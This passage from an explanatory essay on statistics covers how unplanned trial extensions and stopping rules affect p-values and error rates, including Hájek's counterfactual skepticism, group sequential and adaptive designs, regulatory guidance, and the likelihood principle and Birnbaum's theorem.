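Hájek goes further and argues that if there was any chance, however small, that the manager would refuse, then "the manager would have paid" is false. To show that a high chance is not enough, he imagines a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads. Suppose this chance makes it true that the coin would land heads if tossed. Then in 100 million tosses, the same is true of every toss, since nothing distinguishes them, so all of them would land heads. But the chance of that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same standard they would not all land heads. The contradiction disappears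 if one gives up the idea that a high enough chance makes a "would" statement true.

Hájek's second argument rests on the word "might". It sounds contradictory to say that a coin might land tails if tossed and that it would land heads if tossed. The first claim is true of any coin with a chance of tails, so the second must be false. Because modern physics seems to leave at least a tiny chance of almost anything, Hájek concludes that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down". He thinks people may still reasonably assert them. In his 2025 talk *A Chancy Theory of Counterfactuals*, he proposes that a counterfactual is true only when the chance of its second part, given the first, equals 1.

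Others disagree. Mellor (2018) argues in *Chances and Conditionals* that chances do not falsify counterfactuals, since a chance is compatible with hidden factors that settle the outcome. Stefánsson (2017) suggests in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* that basic, unobservable facts about what would have happened make counterfactuals true. If either is right, there could be a fact about what the manager would have done at 0.07, but it would be no easier to discover.

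None of these positions supports the word "meaningless", because a false or undetermined sentence still has a meaning. Hájek's conclusion also doesn't answer the objection that the manager's possible decision undermines the p-value. On his view, "the manager would have paid" is false if there was any chance of a refusal. But the ordinary p-value for 50 patients depends on the claim that the trial would have ended at 50 whatever the data showed, and this claim is also false if there was any chance of an extension.

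### A chance of continuing is enough

Error rates are averages over possible results, so calculating them requires only probabilities for what the manager would have done after each result, not a definite fact. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) uses James Berger and Donald Berry's definition, in which a stopping rule is a list of the probabilities that data collection stops after each possible sequence of data. A firm rule is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

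Suppose the team extends the 50-patient trial with probability q whenever p₁ is above 0.05 and no higher than 0.20, never extends it otherwise, and reports the pooled p-value. Always extending in that window added about 2 percentage points to the type I error rate, so the rate is now about

5% + 2% × q.

If a manager pays after four in ten near misses, the false positive rate is 5.8%. If q is one in a thousand, the rate exceeds 5% by two thousandths of a percentage point. Hájek would still deny that such a team "would have stopped", but so small a chance of continuing has no practical effect on its p-value.

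This also fits an idea of the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, whom Hájek (2014) quotes. She holds that our confidence in a conditional depends on how probable its second part is if we suppose the first. A person can be 40% confident that the manager would have paid at 0.07 without believing in a hidden fact that makes it true or false.

Even without knowing q, we can say that the error rate is between 5% and 7%. The range is the same if q varies within the window, since the extra term is largest when the team always extends and zero when it never does. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% for any q, the team can reject only when the reported p-value is at most 0.036. If the team would never have extended, this threshold lowers its error rate to 3.6%, and the team will miss some real effects unnecessarily.

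Someone who thinks it equally likely that the manager always pays and never pays could replace the range with a single figure, 6%, by averaging the two error rates. That figure is a frequency of errors only if half of such managers really do pay. Otherwise it describes one person's beliefs, and the actual error rate with this manager could still be 7%.

Researchers sometimes don't need to know q. In the withdrawn extension, if q was the chance of payment in the window from 0.05 to 0.08, a useless drug would produce a report of 0.10 or less with probability 10% − 1.7% × q, which is never above 10%. The researchers can therefore defend their 0.10 as long as they know that the manager would not have paid for a worse result, even if they don't know how often the manager would have paid for a better one.

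If the window is also unknown, the range for an extension of 30 patients widens to between 5% and 7.6%. *An Ethical Approach to Peeking at Data* (2014) estimates the error rate for a single extension from the initial sample size, the number of participants added, the significance cutoff and the largest first p-value that would have led to an extension. The first three are on record after a study has been extended, but the last is a counterfactual. The error rate is typically between 5.64% and 8.83%.

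The earlier limit of 9.75% for a single extension assumes that the number of extra patients doesn't depend on how good the first result was. A manager who chooses the number after seeing z₁ can do more damage. For a one-sided test, the chance of a significant pooled result is highest with about 33 extra patients when z₁ is 1.28, and with about 142 when it is 0.84. If the manager always picks the most favourable number, and pays for an enormous second batch after results below zero, the error rate approaches

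0.05 + ¼e^(−1.645²/2) ≈ 11.5%.

So even if the team doesn't know how large a single extension would have been, or which results would have led to it, there is still a limit of 11.5%. To rely on that limit, the team has to know that it would not have extended the study a second time.

### Extensions without a limit

If the number of extensions has no cap and the chance of continuing is unknown, the error rate could be almost anywhere between 5% and 100%. The researcher whose sample grows a hundredfold between looks has at least a 4.9% chance of a false rejection at each look. If this researcher has a 90% chance of continuing after each failure to reject, the error rate is at least about 34%. If the chance of continuing is 99%, the error rate is at least about 84%.

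Those samples soon become impossibly large, but they show why a guess about the researcher's persistence is a poor substitute for a cap. With a cap, persistence matters much less. If a two-sided test on normal data could have had at most ten equally spaced looks, the error rate is at most 19%, however persistent the researcher was. A cap may also be easier to establish than a state of mind. If a manufacturer made only enough of a drug for 80 patients, we don't need to know whether the manager would have paid for 100.

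Whole fields often have no cap on the number of studies, because anyone can start another. Ter Schure and Grünwald examine meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies of the same question. The usual test assumes that the number of studies is unrelated to their results, so a promising first study is no more likely than a disappointing one to be followed by another. They calculate what happens in a "gold rush", where a significant positive first study always leads to another, a non-significant one does so 10% of the time, and a significant negative one never does. For later studies, the chance that a non-significant result leads to another study falls to 2%.

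If the treatment has no effect, 2.5% of all first studies are significantly positive, but 21% of those followed by a second study are. A conventional two-sided 5% test is then wrong in 10% of the series that reach two studies, 23% of those that reach three and 53% of those that reach five. Ter Schure and Grünwald chose the probabilities of a further study to make this effect visible, and do not present them as realistic. They quote Armitage's remark that a positive result attracts interest but may also make it unethical to assign more patients at random, so even whether it makes another study more or less likely can be uncertain. They conclude that nobody can ever fully know the process that determines which studies exist.

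### Whose intention counts?

Amy could at least ask herself what she would have done. But often the decision belongs to several people. To extend the blood-pressure trial, the researchers must ask for more patients and the manager must agree to pay. One journal reviewer may insist on more participants where another would not. Large clinical trials often have a monitoring board, an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping.

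The error rate depends on the chance that more data are collected after each possible result, whoever is responsible, so calculating it doesn't require examining any one person's intentions. If the researchers ask for an extension after 80% of near misses and the manager grants half of those requests, q is 0.4 and the error rate is again 5.8%. Even if the researchers sincerely intended to stop at 50 in every trial, the manager's behaviour belongs in the calculation if the manager would have persuaded them to continue.

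It is hard to find out how such a group behaves. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026) discuss trials with a "soft" futility rule, which allows organisers to stop after disappointing early results but doesn't force them to. Trials that stop under such a rule tend to underestimate the treatment effect, and trials that continue tend to overestimate it. They say the size of the bias in a given trial is impossible to know because nobody enforced the rule.

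One of their examples is seven trials that tested whether BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, protected healthcare workers from Covid-19. Five stopped recruiting early. The vaccine's disappointing results may have influenced those decisions, but ter Schure and colleagues cannot be certain. Other developments in the pandemic, such as the arrival of Covid-specific vaccines in some countries, could also explain them.

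Ter Schure and colleagues contrast this with five trials of tecovirimat, a treatment for mpox, which teams launched under a common protocol without waiting for each other's results. After two had finished and the outbreak had ended, further trials were unlikely. There is good reason to think that different results would not have changed the number of trials, and they accept the conventional analysis.

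People can also agree about what will happen to a trial but disagree about the p-value, if they intend to use the result differently. In *Also Smith and Jones* (2013), Senn tells a story based on a paradox suggested by Don Berry. Smith and Jones are running a drug trial planned for 6,000 patients. Smith wants to look at the results after 3,000 to decide whether to start a trial of a similar product. Jones objects that this will compromise her trial. Smith proposes writing into the protocol that the trial will continue whatever he sees, and that nobody will claim significance from the first 3,000 patients.

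Jones then asks what Smith will do if the halfway result is not significant. Smith admits that he will look again at the end and may start his other trial then. This gives him two chances to act on a false positive, so he agrees to adjust his p-value. The halfway result is not significant. After 6,000 patients, Jones calculates p = 0.049 and Smith calculates p = 0.052. Both leave the company, and their successor, Evans, has to decide whether the trial's result was significant.

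The two numbers are compatible as error rates. Jones makes one decision, at 6,000 patients, and Smith's look doesn't affect how often Jones is wrong. Smith decides whether to start another trial, and can do so at either of two points. Christian Hennig, commenting on the post, suggested using each number for its own decision. Evans made neither plan, so she can't use her past intentions to choose between the numbers.

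Another commenter, Mark, sided with Smith's number because he doubted the protocol. He found it hard to believe that the company would have withheld a significant halfway result. His suspicion conflicts with the recorded plan, and its effect on the error rate depends on how strong a halfway result the company would have acted on. Senn says that Smith appears to have used something like an O'Brien–Fleming rule, which requires a very strong result early. In a typical version, z must reach 2.80 at the halfway point. If the company would certainly have announced success at that threshold, and otherwise used Jones's unadjusted test at the end, the overall error rate is about 5.2%. If it would have announced success only with probability q, the rate is 5% + 0.2% × q. If it would have announced success at the ordinary cutoff of 1.96, the rate is 8.3%.

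Senn himself thinks that the data are the same evidence whether or not anyone looked early, and that Evans should therefore focus on the estimated difference between the treatments and its precision. He considers the p-values relevant, if at all, only to the separate decisions that Smith and Jones had to make.

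## Can a plan written in advance remove the uncertainty?

Smith's proposed protocol fixed how the trial would run but not which p-value would count as its result, so Evans was left with two p-values. A fuller protocol also specifies which one to report. For the blood-pressure trial, it could require the researchers to enrol 50 patients, test the drug once at the one-sided 5% level, and report the p-value from that test as the trial's result, whatever data anyone collects afterwards. If the manager then pays for another 30 patients, they belong to a separate study. Under this protocol, the p-value of 0.10 is valid regardless of what the manager would have paid for.

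If readers enforce the protocol themselves, it does not matter whether the researchers would have kept to it after a near miss. A regulator who counts only the planned test of the first 50 patients will approve 5% of useless drugs, however companies behave. The earlier figure of 5.7% was for a regulator who accepts whatever p-value a company reports. Enforcement requires the company to hand over the planned analysis even if it later extended the trial.

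If the researchers break the rule and report only a pooled p-value of 0.04 from 80 patients, the regulator can still ask for the result at 50 patients. The error rate of the 0.04 is unknown unless someone can work out when these researchers break their rules, which raises all the difficulties described in the last section.

A protocol also can't record a stopping rule that the experimenters haven't chosen. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) cites the statistician Francis Anscombe, who observed in 1954 that many experimenters don't fix a sample size because they haven't decided what the experiment requires or what they can afford. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, traces the distinction between planned and unplanned continuation to the beginnings of sequential analysis in the 1940s. Abraham Wald's sequential plans specified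 in advance whether to stop, and how to continue, for every possible course of the data. Fisher wanted a broader approach that let experimenters learn from their results how to proceed. Shafer argues that classical testing can't accommodate this, because it requires the statistician to name an improbable event before the data arrive and to count its occurrence as evidence against the hypothesis. The statistician won't have named such an event for an unforeseen extension of the experiment.

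### Cutoffs for planned looks

Researchers who know they will want to look at the data early can plan for it. In a *group sequential design*, they test the accumulated data after each of several groups of patients, using stricter cutoffs than they would for a single test.

In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same cutoff at every look. For two equally spaced looks and a two-sided 5% error rate, this cutoff is 2.178, which the statistician in Berger and Wolpert's story rounded to 2.18. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a cutoff that starts high and falls as the data accumulate, in proportion to one over the square root of the share collected. With two looks, the cutoff is 2.797 halfway through and 1.977 at the end.

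| | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for z halfway | 2.178 | 2.797 |
| Two-sided p-value needed halfway | 0.029 | 0.005 |
| Cutoff for z at the end | 2.178 | 1.977 |
| Two-sided p-value needed at the end | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Maximum number of patients | 110 | 101 |
| Average number if the drug works as hoped | 78 | 85 |

The last two rows are for a trial that would need 100 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect with a single test. If the drug has that effect, Pocock's design stops halfway in 59% of trials and O'Brien and Fleming's in 31%, so Pocock's uses fewer patients on average. But a trial that runs to the end under Pocock's design and finishes with p = 0.04 has failed, which is hard to explain to its funders. The final test in O'Brien and Fleming's design is almost the same as an ordinary single test.

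Both designs take account of results that didn't occur. Under O'Brien and Fleming's design, a final p-value of 0.049 is not significant, because half a per cent of trials of a useless drug would already have ended in a false success. Unlike in Amy's experiment, the reader can find the rule for those trials in a document.

### Looks at times nobody fixed

These cutoffs assume a fixed number of looks at fixed points. Monitoring boards meet on calendar dates, and nobody knows in advance how many patients will have enrolled by then. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with a *spending function*. It specifies how much of the total error rate the researchers may have used up by the time they have collected any given share t of the planned data. The function α(t) rises from 0 at the start to the full error rate at t = 1. At the k-th look, the statistician chooses the cutoff c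 so that, under the null hypothesis,

P(no earlier look was significant, and z ≥ c now) = α(t at this look) − α(t at the previous look).

The right-hand side depends only on the current and earlier looks, so nobody has to specify when the next one will be.

Suppose the blood-pressure trial spends its one-sided 5% error rate in proportion to the data, so that α(t) = 0.05t, where t is the fraction of the 50 patients enrolled. If the board meets after 25 patients, as planned, it can spend 2.5% then, which gives a cutoff of 1.96. The remaining 2.5% gives a cutoff of 1.81 at 50 patients. If the meeting is delayed until 30 patients have enrolled, the board can spend 3% then. The cutoffs become 1.88 at the meeting and 1.83 at the end, and the total error rate is still 5%.

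The calculation is correct only if the meeting dates don't depend on the results. A board that brings its next meeting forward because the drug is close to significance gets an extra chance to find a significant result at a favourable moment. The spending function removes the need to predict how fast patients will enrol, but the reader must still trust that the board would have met on the same dates if the results had been less promising.

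### Changing the plan halfway

In 1995, Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger showed how researchers can change the size of a trial in response to its interim results without raising the false-positive rate. They also derived the 11.5% limit on that rate for a team that picks the most favourable extension and pools the data.

Write D for the data at an interim look, and A(D) for the *conditional error*, the probability under the null hypothesis that the original test will still reject, given D. Before the trial starts, the average of A(D) over all the interim data that a useless drug could produce is the error rate of the original test:

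E[A(D)] = α.

After seeing D, the researchers may replace the rest of the trial with any other design and any other test, provided that the new test's chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, B(D), is at most A(D). The error rate of the whole procedure is then

E[B(D)] ≤ E[A(D)] = α.

This inequality holds as long as the researchers would have chosen a redesign within A(D) whatever the interim data, even if nobody knows which redesign they would have chosen.

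Proschan and Hunsberger had researchers choose the function A in advance. Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer instead derived A from the original design. In 2001 they did this for group sequential trials, and in 2004 they extended it to any design at any time. A team with an ordinary protocol can therefore use the principle without having planned to.

For the 50-patient trial with its cutoff of 1.645, suppose that n patients have finished and their test statistic is z. Then

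A = Φ((√(n/50) z − 1.645) / √(1 − n/50)),

where Φ is again the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. After 25 patients with an average difference of 2.0 mmHg, z is 1.0 and A is Φ(−1.33), or 9.2%. The researchers now persuade the manager to pay for 80 patients in total, so 55 remain. They may test those 55 alone at the 9.2% level, which means rejecting if the new patients average at least 1.79 mmHg. If the drug really lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg, the extension raises their chance of a significant result from 57% to 82%, and the error rate over all such trials is still 5%.

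One can also express the new test as a cutoff for the pooled z of all 80 patients:

| Average of the first 25 patients | Chance that the original test will still reject | Cutoff for the pooled z at 80 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mmHg | 1.0% | 1.93 |
| 2.0 mmHg | 9.2% | 1.66 |
| 3.0 mmHg | 20.4% | 1.52 |
| 4.0 mmHg | 37.2% | 1.39 |

After a good start, the cutoff is lower than the usual 1.645. The original plan left only 25 patients to dilute a lucky first half, while the new plan leaves 55, so a useless drug is less likely to stay ahead. The cutoff equals 1.645 when the first 25 patients average 2.1 mmHg. If the team would extend to 80 only after an average at least that high, and would otherwise finish as planned, even testing the ordinary pooled p-value at the 0.05 level keeps the error rate within 5%.

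The redesigned test gives the patients unequal weight. Each of the 55 later patients counts about two thirds as much as each of the first 25, although they took the same drug and had the same measurements taken. Carl-Fredrik Burman and Christian Sonesson objected to this in *Are Flexible Designs Sound?* (2006). The team accepts the unequal weights so that it doesn't have to say which other extensions it would have made. A team that had planned from the start to enrol 80 patients could have weighted them all equally.

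### After the last patient

The conditional error shrinks as a trial that is falling short nears its end. If the average in the 50-patient trial had been 1.81 mmHg throughout, A would have been 7.8% after 25 patients, 6.0% after 45 and 0.3% after 49. After the fiftieth patient it is zero, because the final z of 1.28 is below 1.645 and the original test can no longer reject.

Any extension must then use a test that rejects a true null hypothesis with probability zero. This restriction applies to the manager's extended trials and to any other trial whose single planned test has ended without significance, however many patients the extension adds. If the manager had phoned one patient earlier, the team could have tested new patients at the 0.3% level, which requires a z of at least 2.76.

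Whether any of the allowed type I error is left depends on which analysis the protocol named as final. If it had specified a single test at 80 patients, the same 50 patients with the same z of 1.28 would have been an interim result, with a 15% chance of rejection remaining under the null hypothesis. When the manager withdrew the money, another group could have used that 15% as the significance level for a new study. However, the researchers could not have declared success at 50 patients. Even a p-value of 0.01 at that point would have left only a 62% chance of rejection under the null hypothesis.

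Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, turn this into a general method. They start with any valid test of a fixed number of observations and, after each observation, report the chance under the null hypothesis that the test will reject. Under that hypothesis, the reported number averages at most 5% when the researcher stops, however the data influenced the decision to stop. At the planned end, it equals 1 if the original test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. They credit Müller and Schäfer with the idea of using this chance as a significance level, and extend it to any test with results between 0 and 1. They point out that an ordinary yes-or-no test is a poor first stage because a result of 0 rules out any later rejection. They suspect this is why others hadn't picked up the idea.

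This qualifies Shafer's claim that classical testing forbids unplanned continuation. A classical test can allow it if someone raises the possibility before the test produces its final result.

"Free" refers to power at the planned end. In Koning and van Meer's example, with 100 observations and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the ordinary z-test and their sequential version of it both reject 91% of the time. Wald's sequential test rejects by then 79% of the time if the researcher knows the effect size in advance, and 47% if the researcher has to learn it along the way. But someone who stops early with Koning and van Meer's method usually has a number such as 0.15 rather than a rejection. A rule that rejects once the number exceeds 0.9 can have an error rate of up to 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%. Koning and van Meer attribute this bound to Lan and colleagues (1982).

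### What regulators ask for

Drug regulators mostly require plans, and then prefer methods that remain valid when a trial departs from them. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on common standards, has drafted a guideline on trials that change in response to interim results, published in the United States as FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It covers only changes that the protocol specified before the trial began. It would therefore not cover the manager's offer, just as it does not cover an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results. According to the draft, changing the sample size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the type I error rate if the analysis ignores the change, which agrees with Proschan and Hunsberger's 11.5%.

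The draft asks sponsors to describe the rule they expect to follow, but generally recommends methods that remain valid even if sponsors don't follow it. For changes in sample size, it gives the example of a test that combines the stages of the trial with weights fixed in advance. The redesigned blood-pressure trial in effect did this, because it kept the original plan's equal weighting of two groups, the first 25 patients and all the later ones.

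Rules for giving up on a drug show why regulators prefer such methods. Suppose the protocol for the 50-patient trial requires the team to stop for futility if the first 25 patients have done no better on the drug than on the placebo. Even if the drug doesn't work, a few of those trials would have gone on to reach significance by luck. Stopping them brings the error rate below 5%, so the team could lower its final cutoff from 1.645 to about 1.63. With this *binding* rule, the error rate depends on what the team would have done after a bad start. If it would have carried on, the rate is 5.1%. With a *nonbinding* rule, the statistician keeps the cutoff at 1.645, and the error rate is at most 5% whether or not the team would have stopped. FDA's draft recommends nonbinding rules, noting that the decision to stop may need to consider safety and other information.

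The draft also recommends hiding the interim comparison of the treatments from the sponsor, the investigators and the patients, and showing it only to an independent committee and its statisticians. The stated purpose is to prevent changes in how people run the trial. Hiding the comparison also settles some counterfactual questions, because a manager who can't see the first p-value can't respond to it.

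ICH endorsed the text of its E20 guideline for consultation on 25 June 2025. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies and industry groups, in comments to the European Medicines Agency, objected to having to justify their choice of an adaptive design. E20 was not among the guidelines ICH adopted at its June 2026 meeting, according to *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026).

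### Do researchers keep to their plans?

Trials often miss their planned sample size. *Recruitment and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Walters et al., 2017) reviewed 151 publicly funded British trials and found that 56% reached their final recruitment target and 79% reached at least 80% of it. The p-value is still valid if the shortfall is unrelated to the results. If the blood-pressure trial had run out of volunteers at 44 patients, the researchers could have calculated z for 44 and used the same bell curve. The shortfall would matter if they would have found six more volunteers had the p-value been 0.06. That possibility is easier to rule out when nobody on the team has seen the comparison.

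Outside medicine, researchers increasingly use *preregistration*, which means filing a dated public plan before they see the data. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies published in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017 against their plans. Only two had no deviations, and only one of the others disclosed all of its deviations. The count includes departures of every kind, many of them harmless, so it doesn't show how often researchers changed their sample size after seeing results. Preregistration let readers of those articles check whether a study matched its plan, but they could not assume it did without comparing the two.

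### Eighteen pairs of leukaemia patients

Even a plan that everyone follows has a drawback, and critics of sequential methods have used a cancer trial to show it. In *The Effect of 6-Mercaptopurine on the Duration of Steroid-Induced Remissions in Acute Leukemia*, Freireich and colleagues (1963) tested whether the drug 6-mercaptopurine kept leukaemia from returning. They paired patients in remission and gave one member of each pair the drug and the other a placebo. Each pair counted as a win for the treatment with the longer remission. Their sequential plan, which had a 5% error rate, was to stop once either treatment was far enough ahead. They stopped after 18 pairs, with the drug leading 15 to 3.

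If the plan had been to study exactly 18 pairs, the two-sided p-value would count scores of 15–3, 16–2, 17–1 and 18–0 in either direction:

p = 2 × (816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.008.

So the researchers could claim significance at 0.05, while a team with the same 18 pairs and a fixed plan could have reported 0.008. Anscombe, reviewing Armitage's book on sequential medical trials in the same year, called sequential analysis "a hoax". He thought that experimenters who report all their observations should feel free to stop, continue or change their minds about the stopping rule, since the interpretation should depend only on what they observed. Berger and Berry agreed in *The Relevance of Stopping Rules in Statistical Inference* (1988). On their view, doctors' evidence is no weaker because they check the score out of concern for their patients.

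A defender of the sequential plan can reply that 0.05 and 0.008 measure different things. The 0.05 is the error rate of the whole plan, and it would have been the same if the drug had won the first nine pairs in a row or had only just crossed the line after 50. A fairer comparison is with a sequential p-value for the score of 15–3. Suppose a treatment crosses the stopping line at 9–0, 11–1, 13–2 or 15–3. A standard formula of Armitage's gives this line for a drug expected to win three pairs in four, and the line fits the point where the trial stopped. If the drug does nothing, the chances that either treatment first crosses at those four scores are 0.39%, 0.44%, 0.38% and 0.31%. Stage-wise ordering, which ranks results by how early the trial stopped, adds these chances to give a p-value of about 0.015.

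On that reconstruction, checking after every pair raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.015, still below 0.05. The increase accounts for the chances to stop at 9–0, 11–1 and 13–2, which would have spared later patients a placebo if the drug had done even better. Anscombe's objection applies equally to both p-values, because both include the probabilities of scores that the trial never reached.

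## Do likelihood and Bayesian methods avoid the problem?

A statistician who compares hypotheses only by how probable they make the observed data can ignore scores that never occurred. The *likelihood function* gives that probability for each possible value of the unknown quantity. According to the *likelihood principle*, two data sets with proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence about that quantity.

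Let θ be the chance that the student with 9 right answers out of 12 gets any one question right. If the examiner planned 12 questions, the probability of 9 right answers is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³. If the examiner planned to stop at the third mistake, the probability that it comes on question 12 is 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The first is four times the second for every θ. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must therefore draw the same conclusion from both quizzes, even though their p-values are 0.073 and 0.033.

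Bayesians compare two hypotheses with a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under one divided by their probability under the other. Guessing means that θ is ½. Not guessing covers every other value, so a Bayesian averages over them using a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value was before the quiz. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 alike, the Bayes factor against guessing is

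220 ∫ θ⁹(1 − θ)³ dθ ÷ (220/4096) = 4096 × 9! × 3!/13! = 4096/2860 ≈ 1.43.

Under the other plan, 55 replaces 220 in both places and cancels in the same way. Someone who initially thought guessing and not guessing were equally likely would now put the probability of guessing at 41%. Only good scores counted as extreme in the p-values, so a prior spread evenly from ½ to 1 gives a fairer comparison, with a Bayes factor of 2.7. Even the best-fitting value, θ = ¾, makes these answers only 4.8 times as probable as guessing does.

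### Why the stopping rule cancels

The same thing happens with any stopping rule that depends only on the recorded data. Suppose a researcher collects observations x₁ to xₙ one at a time. Write f(x|θ) for the probability of a single observation, and sₖ for the probability that the researcher stops after the k-th, given the data so far. The probability of collecting exactly these data and then stopping is

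[(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ₋₁) sₙ] × f(x₁|θ) f(x₂|θ) … f(xₙ|θ).

The bracket doesn't contain θ, so it cancels in the ratio of the probabilities under two values of θ. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains intuitively that stopping when the p-value crosses a threshold makes data that cross it especially likely, but does so under both hypotheses.

The bracket also includes only decisions about results that occurred. For the withdrawn extension, it is the probability that the manager refuses to pay at a p-value of 0.10, and it does not include what the manager would have done at 0.07. Whatever the manager would have paid for, the 50 patients' results are 1.6 times as probable if the drug lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg as if it does nothing.

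The more general *stopping rule principle* is that the evidence in the final data does not depend on the rule that ended their collection. It follows from the likelihood principle, provided that the rule gives no information about θ beyond what is in the data. Berger and Wolpert give an example where this condition fails. A success rate is either 0.49, in which case observations arrive about once a second, or 0.51, in which case they arrive about once an hour. The experimenter stops at the first observation to arrive after a minute has passed. Sixty observations would almost prove that the rate is 0.49, however many are successes, because at one an hour the experiment would almost always end after a single observation. Berger and Wolpert's remedy is to record the arrival times as data. Similarly, if the manager withdrew the money because of confidential results from another trial of the drug,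 the withdrawal would itself be evidence.

### Birnbaum's theorem

Bayesians get the likelihood principle from Bayes' theorem, which uses the data only through the likelihood function. In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived it from two principles that many frequentists also accept.

The first principle, *sufficiency*, is that two outcomes with the same sufficient summary carry the same evidence. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once one knows it, the remaining details have the same probabilities for every θ. The second, *conditionality*, is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to perform, the evidence is the same as if the researcher had performed the chosen one without the toss. Demortier relied on this principle in the example of the imprecise particle measurement.

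To apply the proof to the quiz, suppose the examiner tosses a fair coin to choose between the two plans.

1. The combined experiment can produce "heads, and 9 of 12 right" or "tails, and the third mistake on question 12". Given that one of these happened, the probability that it was the first is 220/275, or 80%, whatever θ is.
2. A summary that merges these two outcomes and keeps all others separate is therefore sufficient. By sufficiency, the two outcomes carry the same evidence within the combined experiment.
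3. By conditionality, each carries the same evidence as it would without the coin toss.
4. So 9 right out of 12 carries the same evidence under either plan.

The argument works for any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods. Someone who measures evidence by p-values must give up one of the premises. Reporting 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails violates sufficiency in the combined experiment, while reporting the average, 0.053, after either result violates conditionality.

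Birnbaum soon abandoned the conclusion because it left no way to control the probability of error. He later blamed what he called "the monster of the likelihood axiom" on having treated conditionality as an equivalence.

*On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014) argues that the proof fails. Mayo reads conditionality as saying that once we know which experiment produced the data, we should use that experiment's error rates and not the average over both. Step 2 uses the average, 0.053, for both outcomes. Step 3 requires 0.053 to equal both 0.073 and 0.033, although conditionality matters here only because these values differ. Mayo concludes that a frequentist can accept both principles and still report different p-values for the two quizzes.

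Mayo's critics replied that this changes the premises. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), printed with Mayo's paper, calls Birnbaum's theorem "logically sound" and says his conditionality principle is quite different from the one Mayo uses. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, say that Mayo's version of sufficiency is also non-standard. Birnbaum states both principles as equations about evidence. A measure that gives 0.053 for the combined experiment and 0.073 for the quiz alone violates one of them, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

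Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argues instead that Birnbaum left out a hypothesis, and that adding it makes the result "almost vacuous" because it then depends on a known flaw in conditionality. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, verified the theorem for finite models with Lean, a program that checks proofs, and made the disputed assumption explicit. Unlike equality, the relation "one experiment comes from the other by conditioning" can hold between A and B and between B and C without holding between A and C. Their example is an experiment that a statistician can narrow down in two ways, where neither of the narrower experiments comes from the other. Birnbaum's conclusion follows if one assumes that every such step preserves a single quantity called evidence.

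A restriction that James Durbin proposed in 1970 also blocks the proof. It allows conditioning on the coin only if the coin's result is part of the most compressed sufficient summary of the data. In the quiz it isn't, because that summary merges a heads outcome with a tails outcome. Awkwardly, the statistician would then have to ignore the coin even after 12 right answers out of 12, just because a different score has a match under the other plan.

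Gandenberger (2015), in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, avoids this restriction by replacing sufficiency with another premise. Suppose that half of a spinner's area is red, and the red half contains several regions of unknown size. Gandenberger argues that spinning it once gives the same evidence about those sizes as tossing a fair coin to choose a half and then spinning within that half. Now let P be the probability of the observed outcome, which depends on θ, and imagine an experiment with these probabilities, in simplified form:

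| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ½P | ½(1 − P) |
| Bottom | ½(1 − P) | ½P |

The top right cell contains all the other outcomes of the original experiment. Each row has probability ½, so one can treat the row as the result of a fair coin toss. Given the top row, the table reduces to the original experiment, so the top left cell carries the same evidence as the observed outcome. Each column also has probability ½. Given the left column, the table reduces to an experiment with two results, whose probabilities are P and 1 − P. The observed outcome therefore carries the same evidence as it would if the researcher had recorded only whether it happened, and the probabilities of 10, 11 and 12 right answers no longer matter. A similar table, in which the left column is a quarter as likely as the top row, links the other quiz to the same two-result experiment.

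Gandenberger concludes only that this argument, if one grants its premises, rules out p-values as measures of evidence, not as parts of a decision rule with a known error rate. The dispute is now less about Birnbaum's logic than about whether evidence is a single quantity that his equations describe.

### Freedom to stop

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage introduced psychologists to the practical benefits of the stopping rule principle in 1963. They wrote that many experimenters would like to collect data until they have settled the question or "run out of time, money, or patience", and that the principle lets them do so.

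Jeffrey Rouder illustrated this with simulated data in 2014. In half of his simulated experiments the true mean was 0 (the null hypothesis), and in the others he drew it from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. He kept adding observations until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or he had 25 observations. If the odds are accurate, experiments that end at 3.5 to 1 for the null hypothesis should come from it 3.5 times as often as from the alternative. They did, within simulation error, just as they had with a fixed sample size. This is because the stopping rule multiplies the frequency of any given data set by the same amount under both hypotheses.

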